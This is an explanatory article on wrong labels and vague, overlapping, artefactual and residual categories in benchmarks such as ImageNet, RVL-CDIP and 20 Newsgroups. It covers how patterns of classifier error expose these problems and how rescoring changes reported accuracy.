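# Vague, overlapping and artefactual categories in labelled datasets: how classifier errors reveal them, and what they do to benchmark results

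## What do labels do in a benchmark, and what can be wrong with them?

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs, scanned pages or sentences, each labelled with a category. A scanned page might be labelled "letter" or "memo", and a photograph might be labelled "balloon". Researchers use these datasets to train classifiers, which are programs that assign categories to examples, and then to measure how well the classifiers perform. A benchmark is a dataset that many research groups use for this measurement.

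A benchmark scores a classifier as if every label were correct, but some labels are wrong. Some categories are also so vague, or overlap so much with others, that no label would be clearly right. A classifier's score then depends partly on how well it has learned the labellers' habits.

### How a dataset gets its labels

The makers of a dataset choose the categories, collect examples, label them and divide the result into parts for training and testing. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Datasets* describes how this was done for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that much of the last decade's work in computer vision has relied on. The makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups nouns of the same meaning and arranges them in a tree, with "chair" under "furniture". They searched for those nouns on image search engines and the photo site Flickr.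 Then about 49,000 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged whether each candidate picture showed its intended category. Most people use "ImageNet" to mean a benchmark with 1,000 of these categories, 118 of which are dog breeds.

Those workers answered a yes-or-no question about one proposed category. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the search term therefore usually determined the label, whatever else was in the picture.

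The origin of the labels is less clear for RVL-CDIP, the standard benchmark for classifying documents. It holds 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, all from an archive that American tobacco companies released because of lawsuits. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found no record of who first assigned the labels, though it was most likely library staff. The benchmark's creators chose the 16 categories partly because the archive had at least 25,000 examples of each. They published no definitions of the categories.

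*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) distinguishes the annotation scheme, which lists the available labels, from the guidelines, which tell annotators (the people who attach the labels) when to use each one. RVL-CDIP came with a label set but no guidelines, so anyone checking whether a page was a "letter" could only compare it with the other pages labelled "letter".

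The final step is to split the dataset. RVL-CDIP uses 320,000 pages for training, 40,000 for validation (checking a classifier while its developers are still adjusting it) and 40,000 for the test that produces the published score. Keeping the test pages separate stops a classifier from scoring well by memorising answers, but it doesn't correct bad labels. Researchers have tended to treat test labels as correct so long as they come from the same source as the training labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) call this a fallacy in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*.

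### How a benchmark scores a classifier

Suppose a test set has ten scanned pages, four labelled "letter", four "memo" and two "invoice". A confusion matrix counts how often the classifier predicts each category for pages with each label. In the one below, each row is a labelled category, as is the convention in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library.

| Label | Predicted letter | Predicted memo | Predicted invoice |
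|---|---|---|---|
| letter | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| memo | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| invoice | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The matches lie on the diagonal. There are seven of them, so accuracy, the share of predictions that match the labels, is 70%.

Accuracy does not show where the errors fall, so researchers also score one category at a time. Take "letter". The three labelled letters that the classifier called letters are true positives. The two labelled memos that it called letters are false positives, and the one labelled letter that it called a memo is a false negative. The other four pages, which neither the labels nor the classifier put under "letter", are true negatives. From these counts come three scores:

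- Precision is the share of "letter" predictions that match the labels: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 3/5 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of labelled letters that the classifier found: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 3/4 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.67.

The F1 scores for "memo" and "invoice" are 0.57 and 1.00. The plain average over the three categories is 0.75. It weights each category equally, so two invoices together count as much as four letters.

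All of these numbers depend on the labels. If a reviewer checks the two pages labelled "memo" that the classifier assigned to "letter" and finds that they are letters, correcting the labels raises accuracy to 90% and precision for "letter" to 1.00, although the classifier has not changed. If the two pages are instead letters laid out as memos, accuracies of 70% and 90% are both defensible, and looking harder at the pages will not settle which is right.

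The second puzzle arises because the dataset is single-label: each example gets exactly one category. A multi-label dataset may give an example several, and a prediction that includes only some of them can be scored in different ways. *MLMC* (Doknic, Möller and Kralj, 2025), a paper on software for comparing classifiers, shows a four-second recording labelled "child" and "female", for which several classifiers predicted only "child". Counted label by label, that is one true positive and one false negative. Accuracy as scikit-learn computes it for multi-label data is zero, because the predicted set has to match the labelled set exactly. The Jaccard index, which Doknic and colleagues use for single examples, divides the number of labels in both sets by the number in either, and gives one half. Volkov and colleagues score their own multi-label version of ImageNet more leniently, counting any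 one of an image's valid labels as correct, so under their rule "child" alone would count as correct.

Confusion matrices also work badly when one item can have several labels. To build one for the recordings, Doknic and colleagues had to treat every combination of labels as a separate category, so seven labels produced an 80-by-80 table.

### Wrong labels and defective categories

A wrong label does not fit its example, though the category itself may be sound. A defective category is one that people cannot apply consistently. In *Label Errors in the Tobacco3482 Dataset*, Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) found many cases of both in a smaller collection from the tobacco archive, with 3,482 pages in ten categories. Some pages labelled "letter" are plainly memos, and changing the label fixes the error. Others are reports written as memos. Both categories apply to these pages, but the dataset allows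 only one label per page, so either choice leaves out something true.

The UN Statistics Division's *Best Practice Guidelines for Developing International Statistical Classifications* (2022) recommend a consistent conceptual basis, clear definitions, mutually exclusive categories that together cover everything, and a practical way to tell the categories apart using the available information. The guidelines are for statistical classifications, such as those of occupations and industries, rather than for machine learning. They are still a fair standard for a single-label benchmark, though multi-label datasets don't need mutually exclusive categories.

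A category is too general when it covers such different things that people cannot agree on what belongs in it. For example, people might agree that a lamp belongs in a packing box labelled "household items" but disagree about a bicycle. Breadth alone is not a problem. The "resume" category in RVL-CDIP contains ordinary CVs, biographical sketches from grant applications, third-person biographies of executives and even business cards, yet Larson and Leach judged only 1.5% of its labels wrong, the lowest rate among the 16 categories.

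A category is too specific when it requires a distinction that the examples do not show or the annotators cannot see. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to anyone but an expert. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This was technically a wrong label, since a right answer existed, but an ordinary annotator with only the picture had little chance of finding it.

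Two categories overlap when one example can properly belong to both, as yoghurt belongs under "dairy" and "breakfast". ImageNet has separate categories for "sunglasses" and "sunglass", and for "laptop" and "notebook computer". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists both pairs as near-synonyms to non-experts. ImageNet also has "mushroom" alongside "bolete", which is a kind of mushroom. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reported that about 5% of ImageNet's categories have such problems, and noted that the resulting loss of accuracy is not due to the classifier.

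Some examples belong to two categories only because they contain two things. An ImageNet photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The problem here is the limit of one label per image, not the category "desk". Cropping the picture to one object solves it, which is why Volkov and colleagues use such crops. Cropping does not help with a woollen cardigan, which is both "cardigan" and "wool" however tightly the picture is cropped.

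An artefactual category reflects how someone collected or processed the data rather than what the examples are. For example, a phone's address book may have a group called "imported" for contacts copied over when the owner changed phones. When Doknic and colleagues gave six test users a set of scientific papers with topic labels, at least two identified the label "unclear" as a problem, and it was an artefact of the data. Artefacts can also occur within a sound category. RVL-CDIP contains 494 pages whose text includes the phrase "image not available", most of them placeholders for documents missing from the online archive, and 375 of these pages are labelled "advertisement".

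A label set can also lack a category that some examples need. A form that offers only "cat" and "dog", for instance, has no right answer for the owner of a parrot. Because every example in the dataset must have a label, those that fit no category still get one, and changing it to another label in the set can't make it right.

Three large reviews have counted these cases by hand. The ImageNet figures are for its validation set, on which researchers usually report their scores.

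| Dataset | Label wrong | Several categories fit | No category fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | 3.8% | 1.5% | 5.2% |
| Tobacco3482 | 7.4% | 16.7% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet | about 12% | 33.3% | 3.8% |

The columns do not mean quite the same thing in each row. In ImageNet they can overlap. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, so its label is wrong and it also needs two new ones. The two datasets from the same archive have different categories, but the reviewers' rules probably explain a good part of the gap between 1.5% and 16.7%. Larson and Leach accepted RVL-CDIP's labelling conventions where these were consistent, such as putting a handwritten letter under "handwritten", and recorded a page as fitting several categories only where there was no consistent convention. Lim and colleagues listed every category that fitted.

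### What a disagreement can mean

A confusion matrix records an error whenever a classifier's prediction differs from the label, whether the classifier is wrong, the label is wrong, or the categories don't settle the case. Lim and colleagues reviewed the 554 "mistakes" that DiT, a strong document classifier, made on Tobacco3482. In 147 of them, DiT had chosen a category that the reviewers also accepted as valid. In another 49, the page fitted no category, so no prediction could have been right. Excluding both groups leaves 358 mistakes.

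The remedy for a bad label depends on its cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They use "error" only for cases where an annotator did not follow the instructions, which calls for retraining or feedback. They use "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions do not contain enough information to decide on a label, which calls for rewriting the instructions or the categories. They use "impossibility" for cases where the example itself does not contain enough information, as with an illegible scan, and better annotators will not help. They cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated every case of low agreement as annotator error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. If the task was ambiguous, this was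 unfair to the workers and did not fix the problem.

Agreement between annotators does not prove that a label is right either, because they can share a misreading or follow a vague instruction in the same way.

Whether a problem counts as a wrong label or a defective category also depends on whether someone has written a rule for the case. Scanned cheques appear in RVL-CDIP under both "budget" and "invoice", and the original release gave no reason to prefer either. Larson and Leach found that cheques made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they first reviewed and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they assigned cheques to "budget". Their rule made "invoice" a wrong label for a cheque, where previously it had been a sign that the boundary between the two categories was undefined.

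This is a sensible way to repair a dataset, but it means that the number of wrong labels depends on the rules used. This matters most for "letter", the worst category in RVL-CDIP, where the reviewers marked 15.5% of the labels as wrong and found that another 15.3% of the pages fitted no category. Many of the errors involve the distinction between "letter" and "memo", which Larson and Leach still describe as frequently unclear after about two years of reviewing pages and revising the criteria.

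## How do categories become too general, too specific, overlapping or artefactual?

Most defective categories come from ordinary decisions about where to get category names, how to find examples, what to ask annotators, and where to put examples that fit no other category. The first three led to defective categories in ImageNet.

Each category that ImageNet took from WordNet is a set of synonyms with a short definition. The synonyms are sometimes loose, as in the set that contains "diaper", "nappy" and "napkin". Some words also belong to several sets, so ImageNet has two categories called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

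Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that the workers who checked each proposed ImageNet label saw its WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia, but no alternative categories. A worker could truthfully agree that a picture showed a weasel without knowing that ImageNet also had categories for minks and polecats.

Asking a yes-or-no question about one category at a time is enough if the categories exclude one another, because a yes to one is then a no to all the others. Many of WordNet's categories overlap, however, and this kind of question could not reveal the overlap.

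Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, attribute the problem to the use of WordNet, a dictionary that separates things by what words mean, when an annotator has only the picture to go by. For example, two pictures labelled "dulcimer" show quite different kinds of instrument. Giunchiglia and colleagues would rather divide objects by visible features, such as whether an instrument has taut strings and then how many. This suits musical instruments, but it would not help with similar-looking animals that people still want to tell apart.

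### Categories that contain their neighbours

The ImageNet category "tusker" means any animal with tusks. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that it includes all of the category "African elephant" and part of "Indian elephant", since female Indian elephants have short tusks or none. When scoring classifiers, they accept "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant" but not the reverse, because a picture labelled "tusker" might show a boar.

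ImageNet's creators meant to avoid overlapping categories. They stated that no category was the parent of another, but Kisel and colleagues conclude that this is wrong. Choosing categories from separate branches of a tree doesn't prevent overlap either. "African elephant" sorts animals by species and "tusker" sorts them by teeth, so the same animal can belong to both.

"Weasel" is a harder case because people disagree about which animals the word covers. In British English it means one small species and a few close relatives, while in American English it often covers the whole family, including otters and badgers. WordNet defines it as a small carnivorous mammal with short legs and a long body and neck, a description that also fits minks, polecats and ferrets.

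Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel this category and three of its neighbours. Each has 50 pictures in the validation set.

| Category | Correct labels | What many of the other pictures were |
|---|---|---|
| weasel | 44% | polecats (16%), domestic ferrets (10%) |
| mink | 68% | too unclear to identify (30%) |
| polecat | 32% | domestic ferrets (40%) |
| black-footed ferret | 2% | domestic ferrets (80%) |

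The figure for "weasel" assumes the narrow meaning. The expert also found minks, otters and badgers in this class, each making up 6% of the pictures. If "weasel" means the whole family, these pictures and those of polecats and ferrets are all correctly labelled, and the share of correct labels rises from 44% to 88%. As with the cheques in RVL-CDIP, the number of wrong labels depends on the labelling rule, and WordNet's definition was too vague to serve as one.

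### Categories finer than the annotators could see

"Black-footed ferret" has the opposite problem. It names a single wild species, but only one of its 50 validation pictures shows that species. Forty show domestic ferrets, which have no category of their own.

Pictures of pet ferrets ended up in the black-footed ferret category for several reasons. WordNet lists plain "ferret" as a synonym for the black-footed ferret, though most people use the word for the pet. Pictures of pets are also presumably much easier to find online than pictures of a rare wild animal. The workers then had to reject the pictures of pets, which few people could do. Domestic ferrets descend from European polecats and still interbreed with them, and even experts can have difficulty telling the two apart. Relabeling can remove the wrong pictures, but it would leave the category with only one example. Kisel and colleagues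 conclude that the category needs new pictures.

The category "iPod" is too specific in another way. An iPod is easy to recognise, but it is one company's product, and the dataset has no category for other companies' music players. Kisel and colleagues ask whether "music player" would have been a more durable choice.

Peychev and colleagues went through all 1,000 ImageNet categories and grouped those that an untrained person could reasonably confuse, such as "French horn" and "cornet". This produced 161 groups of between 2 and 31 categories and left only 74 categories ungrouped. The grouping rests on their own judgement, and a confusable category can still have good labels. But the workers who originally labelled the images were untrained, so nearly all of the categories were open to this kind of mistake.

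### Overlaps in the words and overlaps in the pictures

WordNet clearly distinguishes "sunglasses" from "sunglass", a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. Hardly anyone uses "sunglass" that way, and in ImageNet both categories contain pictures of sunglasses. The overlap arose during image collection, because workers approved pictures of sunglasses for "sunglass" even though they had seen the definition of the lens.

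Categories with distinct meanings can still overlap in pictures when one names a part of the other. Nearly every photograph of a sports car could also have the label "car wheel", and the same goes for "computer keyboard" and "space bar". Other pairs overlap because the things they name tend to appear together, such as "microphone" and "stage", or "sea anemone" and "anemone fish".

Cropping can separate a computer mouse from the desk it sits on, but it is less useful for a car and its wheels, because only the wheel can be cropped without including the other object. Volkov and colleagues drew 96,051 boxes around the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures. Their strictest test required each crop to contain exactly one labelled object, so they excluded overlapping boxes, leaving 38,628 crops. Such a test excludes a wheel boxed inside a boxed car, so it avoids the overlap between the two categories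 without resolving it.

Kisel and colleagues found 151 categories with problems of these kinds and sorted them into 48 groups. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written category names, had an accuracy of 73.5% on these categories and 86.6% on the rest. Part of this gap arises because they started from categories on which another classifier made many errors, so the list was likely to contain hard categories. This method could also miss defects that caused no errors.

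Volkov and colleagues changed the procedure that had allowed the overlaps. Their annotators worked on groups of categories with the same parent in WordNet, so that they would usually see confusable categories together. They looked through the pictures first, then wrote a working definition of each category and a new name if the old one was misleading. Contrary to the team's expectations, earlier studies of ImageNet's flaws were not enough for writing reliable guidelines in advance, so the team had to keep revising names and definitions after labelling had begun. Shared definitions also carry a risk, because a mistake in one affects every picture in its category.

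### Word senses that experts cannot separate

WordNet's fine divisions also cause problems in text datasets. Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which of a word's listed meanings fits a sentence, such as whether a "bank" is a riverside or a company. The standard English benchmark uses WordNet's lists of senses, so each sense is in effect a category. WordNet has separate senses of "however" for concession and for contrast. For a sample of 100 words, WordNet lists an average of 4.44 senses per word, compared with an average of 3.24 in five professional dictionaries.

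In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the remaining errors on a word sense disambiguation benchmark come from the models or the labels. They started with 4,917 words in context, whose labels other researchers had corrected in 2022. Eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 chose a sense for each word. In 363 cases, at least six variants chose a different sense from the label, and these cases went to human review.

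Three professional lexicographers then chose senses independently. They did not know which sense was the existing label or which the models had preferred. However, the screen highlighted every sense that an earlier annotation or a model had favoured, which may have influenced them. A sense became the label if at least two of the three chose it. This changed 211 labels and left 96 the same. The other 56 cases were removed from the benchmark, 27 because at least two lexicographers found them unanswerable and 29 because all three gave different answers.

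Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about talks held during "the past week", "week" was labelled with the sense "seven consecutive days starting on Sunday". All three lexicographers chose the sense that allows any seven consecutive days.

Other cases have no clear answer, such as a sentence in which a quotation is followed by "says Ray White". WordNet has separate senses of "say" for expressing something in words, uttering it aloud and declaring an opinion, and the sentence does not show whether White was speaking or writing. The lexicographers disagreed about which sense applied, and they would probably have disagreed again in another round of labelling.

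All three chose the same sense in only 35.5% of the 363 cases. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.537. Philippov and colleagues then merged related senses, using a coarser list they had developed for a learners' dictionary. When the same answers were regrouped this way, all three agreed in 63.1% of cases, and kappa rose to 0.740.

Merging categories can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so some of this rise was automatic. To find out how much, they merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the groups the same size. The random merges raised kappa by 0.093 on average, a little under half the original rise. With three coarse sense lists from other researchers, kappa reached only 0.575 to 0.683. So WordNet draws distinctions that experts cannot apply consistently, but how much of the disagreement disappears depends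 a good deal on who merges the senses.

Philippov and colleagues blame both wrong labels and overly fine senses, and treat them as separate problems because relabeling fixes only the labels. Their scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in choosing the cases, give a rough idea of how much each problem contributes. The model's answers are the same in every row.

| Labels used for scoring | Accuracy |
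|---|---|
| Labels from 2022 | 92.1% |
| Lexicographers' corrections | 94.9% |
| Lexicographers' corrections, related senses merged | 98.6% |

The model at first appeared to get 7.9% of the words wrong. Correcting labels removes 2.8 percentage points and merging senses removes another 3.7, though some of the second reduction is again automatic. The split is also approximate because the lexicographers reviewed only cases where GPT-5.5's answer differed from the label, so wrong labels that matched its answer remain.

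WordNet also lacks some senses that readers need. At least one lexicographer declined to answer in 77 of the 363 cases, most often because no listed sense applied. In one sentence, the writer wished that politicians were "mute" instead of eloquently concerned, but the only listed sense was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. A label set can be too fine in one place and have gaps in another, and merging labels doesn't fill the gaps.

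### Subjects that share their material

Subject categories for research papers overlap because the subjects do. *Large Scale Subject Category Classification of Scholarly Papers* (Kandimalla, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2020) trained classifiers on about 9 million abstracts in 104 categories from Web of Science, an index of academic publications. The classifiers assigned a large share of the papers labelled "geology" or "mineralogy" to "geochemistry and geophysics", and many zoology papers to biology or ecology.

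The dataset already excluded every paper with more than one category, including those that most obviously belonged to both geology and mineralogy. The classifier still confused these two subjects with geochemistry, so a paper with only one label can evidently fit more than one subject.

The obvious remedy for overlapping categories is to merge them. Kandimalla and colleagues combined the three earth-science categories into one and merged other closely related categories, leaving 74. The F1 score for geology rose from 0.83 to 0.88, and the overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.78. But classification is easier with fewer categories, so a better score is weak evidence that a merger was right. They also consulted specialists, one of whom advised them to keep "materials science" and "metallurgy" separate, although papers in the two use much the same vocabulary. A shared vocabulary is a reason to look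 at two categories more closely, but someone who knows the subject still has to decide whether they are the same.

### Labels that record where an example came from

An artefactual category can have a sensible name, but its contents reflect how the data was collected. ImageNet pictures were usually labelled with the search term that found them, so "planetarium" in practice meant whatever a search for planetariums returned. In the validation set, 34 of the 50 pictures in that category show the same building in Buenos Aires. Kisel and colleagues also found 797 validation pictures with an exact copy in the training set, and in every case the two copies had different labels. The most likely explanation is that two searches returned the same picture and each copy was labelled with the term that found it.

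20 Newsgroups, a standard dataset for classifying text, contains nearly 20,000 messages from the 1990s, each labelled with the name of the discussion group where someone posted it. Researchers generally treat these names as topics. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) read the first 100 messages labelled "alt.atheism" and judged that only 26 were about atheism.

One of the other messages is about whether television, drugs or sex outside marriage causes depression. Cech and colleagues traced it to a discussion of whether the spread of atheism was making people depressed. Anyone following that discussion would have seen the connection, but readers of the dataset can't because it presents each message alone.

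The figure of 26 is probably low, because Cech and colleagues judged strictly. They ruled, for example, that a welcome notice for new readers of alt.atheism was not about atheism. They also checked only one of the 20 groups, and they took its first 100 messages in order instead of a random sample. Still, even a much more lenient reader would find many messages that do not match the group's name.

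A classifier can also score well on such labels without learning any topic. In the dataset, 3% of authors wrote about a third of the lines, so recognising a few frequent posters may help the classifier guess the group.

A model that predicts the right group has learned something real about the groups, and it would be useful for suggesting where to post a message. Cech and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model trained on the assumption that these labels are topics gives meaningless results. The mistake is to report the model's score as a measure of how well it recognises topics. Cech and colleagues looked at 15 papers that used the dataset, and none explained in any detail why it suited their purpose.

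Labels taken from the way data were collected can be accurate. Cech and colleagues contrast 20 Newsgroups with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. MNIST's labels come from forms that census employees and high-school students filled in under controlled conditions, and all of the first 100 images labelled "0" show a zero. The forms controlled what people wrote, but nothing comparable kept members of the alt.atheism newsgroup on topic.

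### Why "other" has no content of its own

Residual categories such as "other" and "miscellaneous" hold whatever the named categories leave out. Kandimalla and colleagues created one called "Others" because their classifier did poorly on subjects with few papers. It combined the 24 subjects that each had fewer than 10,000 training abstracts. One of them was art, which had 15 abstracts, while physics had 734,000. The subjects in "Others" had nothing in common except that they were small in this dataset.

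A classifier can learn "physics" from words that physics papers share. A residual category such as "Others" is hard to learn because its papers share no such words. The classifier has to learn each small subject separately or recognise that a paper belongs to none of the 80 large ones. Kandimalla and colleagues trained a second classifier to sort the papers in "Others" into their 24 subjects, with F1 scores between 0.92 and 0.97. The subjects were easy to tell apart, as one would expect of a category with no common content.

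The contents of a residual category also depend on the rest of the label set. If an office has folders for "invoices", "contracts" and "other", its holiday requests go under "other". If someone adds a folder for holiday requests, the requests no longer belong under "other", even though they haven't changed. A classifier trained on the old labels will now get them wrong. Similarly, what belongs in the 20 Newsgroups category "talk.religion.misc" depends on which religious topics have their own group, as atheism and Christianity do.

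An annotator may choose "other" because an example fits no category, fits two equally well, or is unreadable. Someone who later sees only the label cannot tell which reason applied. Doknic and colleagues' label "unclear" has much the same weakness.

Leaving out a residual category can also cause mislabelling. ImageNet has no such category, and an expert who relabelled the images in the weasel and neighbouring categories found voles, martens and tayras, which have no ImageNet categories of their own. A "none of these" category would have been correct for those images and kept them out of four other categories, though it would be a poor category to train a classifier on.

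### The same category in different uses

Whether a category is too broad depends on what people use it for. Giunchiglia and colleagues point out that one object recognition system may have to recognise that something is a guitar, while another has to identify which guitar it is. Similarly, a single category for ferrets and polecats would suit most users of an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it would be useless to a biologist counting black-footed ferrets in the wild.

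The research subjects also show that whether a category is too general depends on its use. Kandimalla and colleagues wanted to improve searches for terms with several meanings, such as "IR", which means "infrared" to a physicist and "information retrieval" to a computer scientist. Broad subjects are enough to separate those meanings. But a merged "geology" category would be too broad for a mineralogist browsing for new work, even though the merger raised the classifier's score.

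A benchmark's users have different purposes, so no single level of detail will suit them all. One solution is to keep the fine labels and score at more than one level. Philippov and colleagues let users of their benchmark choose between fine and merged senses for the same set of answers. Peychev and colleagues sort classes into 161 groups and count confusing two classes in the same group as a minor error.

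Fine labels have an advantage over broad ones because merging them later takes only a list of which categories go together, while splitting a broad category means going back to every example in it. Merging even corrects some mistakes. For example, the 40 domestic ferrets labelled "black-footed ferret" would all be correct under "ferret". But merging only works if annotators were able to apply the fine labels at least roughly. Those 40 pictures do show ferrets, whereas merging subjects would not make "atheism" a correct label for a message about television and depression.

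## Which patterns of classifier error point to a defective category?

A classifier can separate two categories only if their examples differ in a way it can detect. It has to guess between categories that contain the same things. If one category contains several different things, some of them will look more like the contents of other categories. Both problems leave patterns in a confusion matrix. *Neo* (2021), a paper on displaying these matrices, surveyed 20 machine-learning practitioners at Apple, seven of whom used the matrices to look for patterns in a model's errors, such as pairs of categories that it confuses in only one direction.

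A weak classifier or too few training examples can produce much the same errors, so an error pattern alone justifies examining a category but not changing it.

### An invented example

Suppose a single-label dataset sorts research papers into five topics. The table shows a classifier's predictions for 420 test papers, with a row for each label.

| Label | physics | optics | acoustics | sound research | unclear |
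|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| physics | 30 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| optics | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| acoustics | 5 | 0 | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| sound research | 5 | 0 | 46 | 49 | 0 |
| unclear | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The classifier assigns only 30 of the 100 papers labelled "physics" to that category. It assigns the other 70 to optics, acoustics and sound research, which are all parts of physics. This pattern is consistent with "physics" being too general for this label set, since a paper on lenses labelled "physics" fits "optics" at least as well.

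"Acoustics" and "sound research" look like two names for one subject. The classifier assigns 190 of the 200 papers with these labels to one of the two categories, but its choice matches the label for only 99 of those 190, barely better than chance. The errors are split almost evenly, with 45 in one direction and 46 in the other.

The classifier never predicts "unclear", even for papers with that label. The row is easy to overlook because its counts are small, but the classifier assigns 35% of its papers to optics, the same percentage as for physics, where it does get some papers right. The "unclear" label presumably records that somebody had trouble with a paper, and the classifier can't detect that from the paper's words.

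### Rescoring the example

The table below changes the scoring one step at a time. The classifier's predictions stay the same throughout.

| Scoring | Correct | Papers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 219 | 420 | 52.1% |
| "Acoustics" and "sound research" merged | 310 | 420 | 73.8% |
| "Unclear" papers left out as well | 310 | 400 | 77.5% |
| Any narrower topic also accepted for "physics" | 380 | 400 | 95.0% |

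Merging the two categories for sound turns 91 errors into correct answers. The merge is justified if someone who knows the field confirms that the two names cover the same papers. As with the earth-science categories, the higher score does not show that they do. Merging "physics" with "optics", which are different subjects, would also raise the original score, by 45 correct answers.

Leaving out "unclear" is reasonable if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier recognises topics, since "unclear" is not a topic. Whoever leaves it out should report that the score excludes 20 papers. Reading those papers and giving them topic labels where possible would be better, because some probably have an obvious topic.

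The last step is not justified as it stands. Every other remaining topic is part of physics, so under this rule no prediction for a "physics" paper could be wrong. A classifier that answered "optics" for all 100 would be marked correct every time, even for the papers about sound. A reviewer has to read the 70 papers and accept only the predictions that fit. If 50 of them fit, accuracy would be 90%.

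A safer rule, which Peychev and colleagues applied to "tusker" and "African elephant", accepts the broad category for an example with the narrow label, but not the reverse. Every optics paper is a physics paper, so "physics" is a true answer, though not a very informative one. After the first two changes, this rule would accept the 20 optics and sound papers that were classified as "physics" and raise accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. Using both rules together would raise it to 100%, so a high score can mean little if the scoring is lenient enough.

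### Other causes of the same errors

A classifier trained with only five papers on a topic will often miss it, however well defined the topic is. *DRAGON* (2026), on classifying software repositories, therefore separates rare labels that the classifier seldom finds from overlapping ones such as "web application" and "website". Telling these problems apart depends on the number of papers per topic in the training set, not the test set. One check is to retrain the classifier with equal numbers of papers per topic, or with progressively more papers. Extra papers should reduce errors on a rare topic, but they will not help the classifier separate "acoustics" from "sound research" if the two are the same.

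The direction of the errors is also informative. Classifiers tend to favour categories that were common in training, so if "acoustics" had been common and "sound research" rare, most of the errors should have been "sound research" items labelled "acoustics". Instead, the errors were split almost evenly between the two directions, which a shortage of training examples alone does not easily explain.

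The errors may also come from a weak classifier, and trying better ones is a way to check. *Page image classification for content-specific data processing* (2025) recommends examining the labelled data when the same confusions recur across several models. The models should be as different as possible, since two versions of one model may share a weakness.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) applied this check to pairs of ImageNet categories that annotators had trouble telling apart, often accepting both labels for the same picture. Models still did well on some of these pairs, but on others even the best models had an accuracy below 40%, and none was much better than chance at choosing between the two categories. Newer models had made little progress on those pairs, although they had improved on ImageNet as a whole. A pair on which newer models fail to improve is a much better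 candidate for overlap than one on which a single model does badly.

A classifier's success is harder to interpret than its errors. The paper suggests that models could separate some of the confusing pairs because the original image searches had returned different pictures for each name. A classifier may then have learned an artefact of how the images were collected rather than a distinction that people would recognise.

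People's confusion also needs checking, because it depends on how the question is asked. The annotators sometimes accepted as many as ten labels for a single object when they judged one label at a time, but far fewer when they had to choose among several shown together. A test of whether people can distinguish "acoustics" from "sound research" should therefore show them both names.

A category that a classifier never recognises may be sound but badly named. OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to written names, recognised none of the pictures in ImageNet's "sorrel" category when Kisel and colleagues gave it that name. Sorrel is a colour of horse, but the word more often means a plant. When they changed the name to "common sorrel horse", OpenCLIP recognised 98% of the pictures.

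The same check gave a different result for "canoe". OpenCLIP recognised 48% of the validation pictures under that name and 100% under "kayak". Here the new name worked better because all the pictures show kayaks, for which ImageNet has no category.

### Tiger cats and notebook computers

Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on ImageNet's training images and tabulated its predictions for two groups of suspect categories. The results for the cat categories are below, as percentages of each row.

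| Label | tiger cat | tabby cat | tiger | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger cat | 6.9 | 57.2 | 23.8 | 12.1 |
| tabby cat | 8.5 | 76.4 | 0 | 15.1 |
| tiger | 0 | 0.1 | 99.2 | 0.7 |

"Tiger cat" is almost an empty category. OpenCLIP classified only 6.9% of the pictures with that label as "tiger cat" and most of the rest as "tabby cat" or "tiger".

The predictions of "tabby cat" reflect an overlap between the categories "tabby cat" and "tiger cat". WordNet defines a tiger cat as "a cat having a striped coat" and a tabby as "a cat with a grey or tawny coat mottled with black". Some dictionaries count stripes as a kind of mottling, and most treat tiger cats as a kind of tabby. An annotator therefore has no good way to choose between the two labels for a grey striped cat.

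OpenCLIP predicted "tiger" for 23.8% of the pictures labelled "tiger cat", and these predictions reflect wrong labels. A weak classifier is an unlikely explanation, because OpenCLIP recognised 99.2% of the pictures labelled "tiger" and did not mistake tabbies for tigers. Kisel and colleagues take the 23.8% as an estimate of how many "tiger cat" pictures show actual tigers. Merging "tiger cat" with "tabby cat" would make 64.1% of the predictions for "tiger cat" pictures correct, but the tigers would still need new labels.

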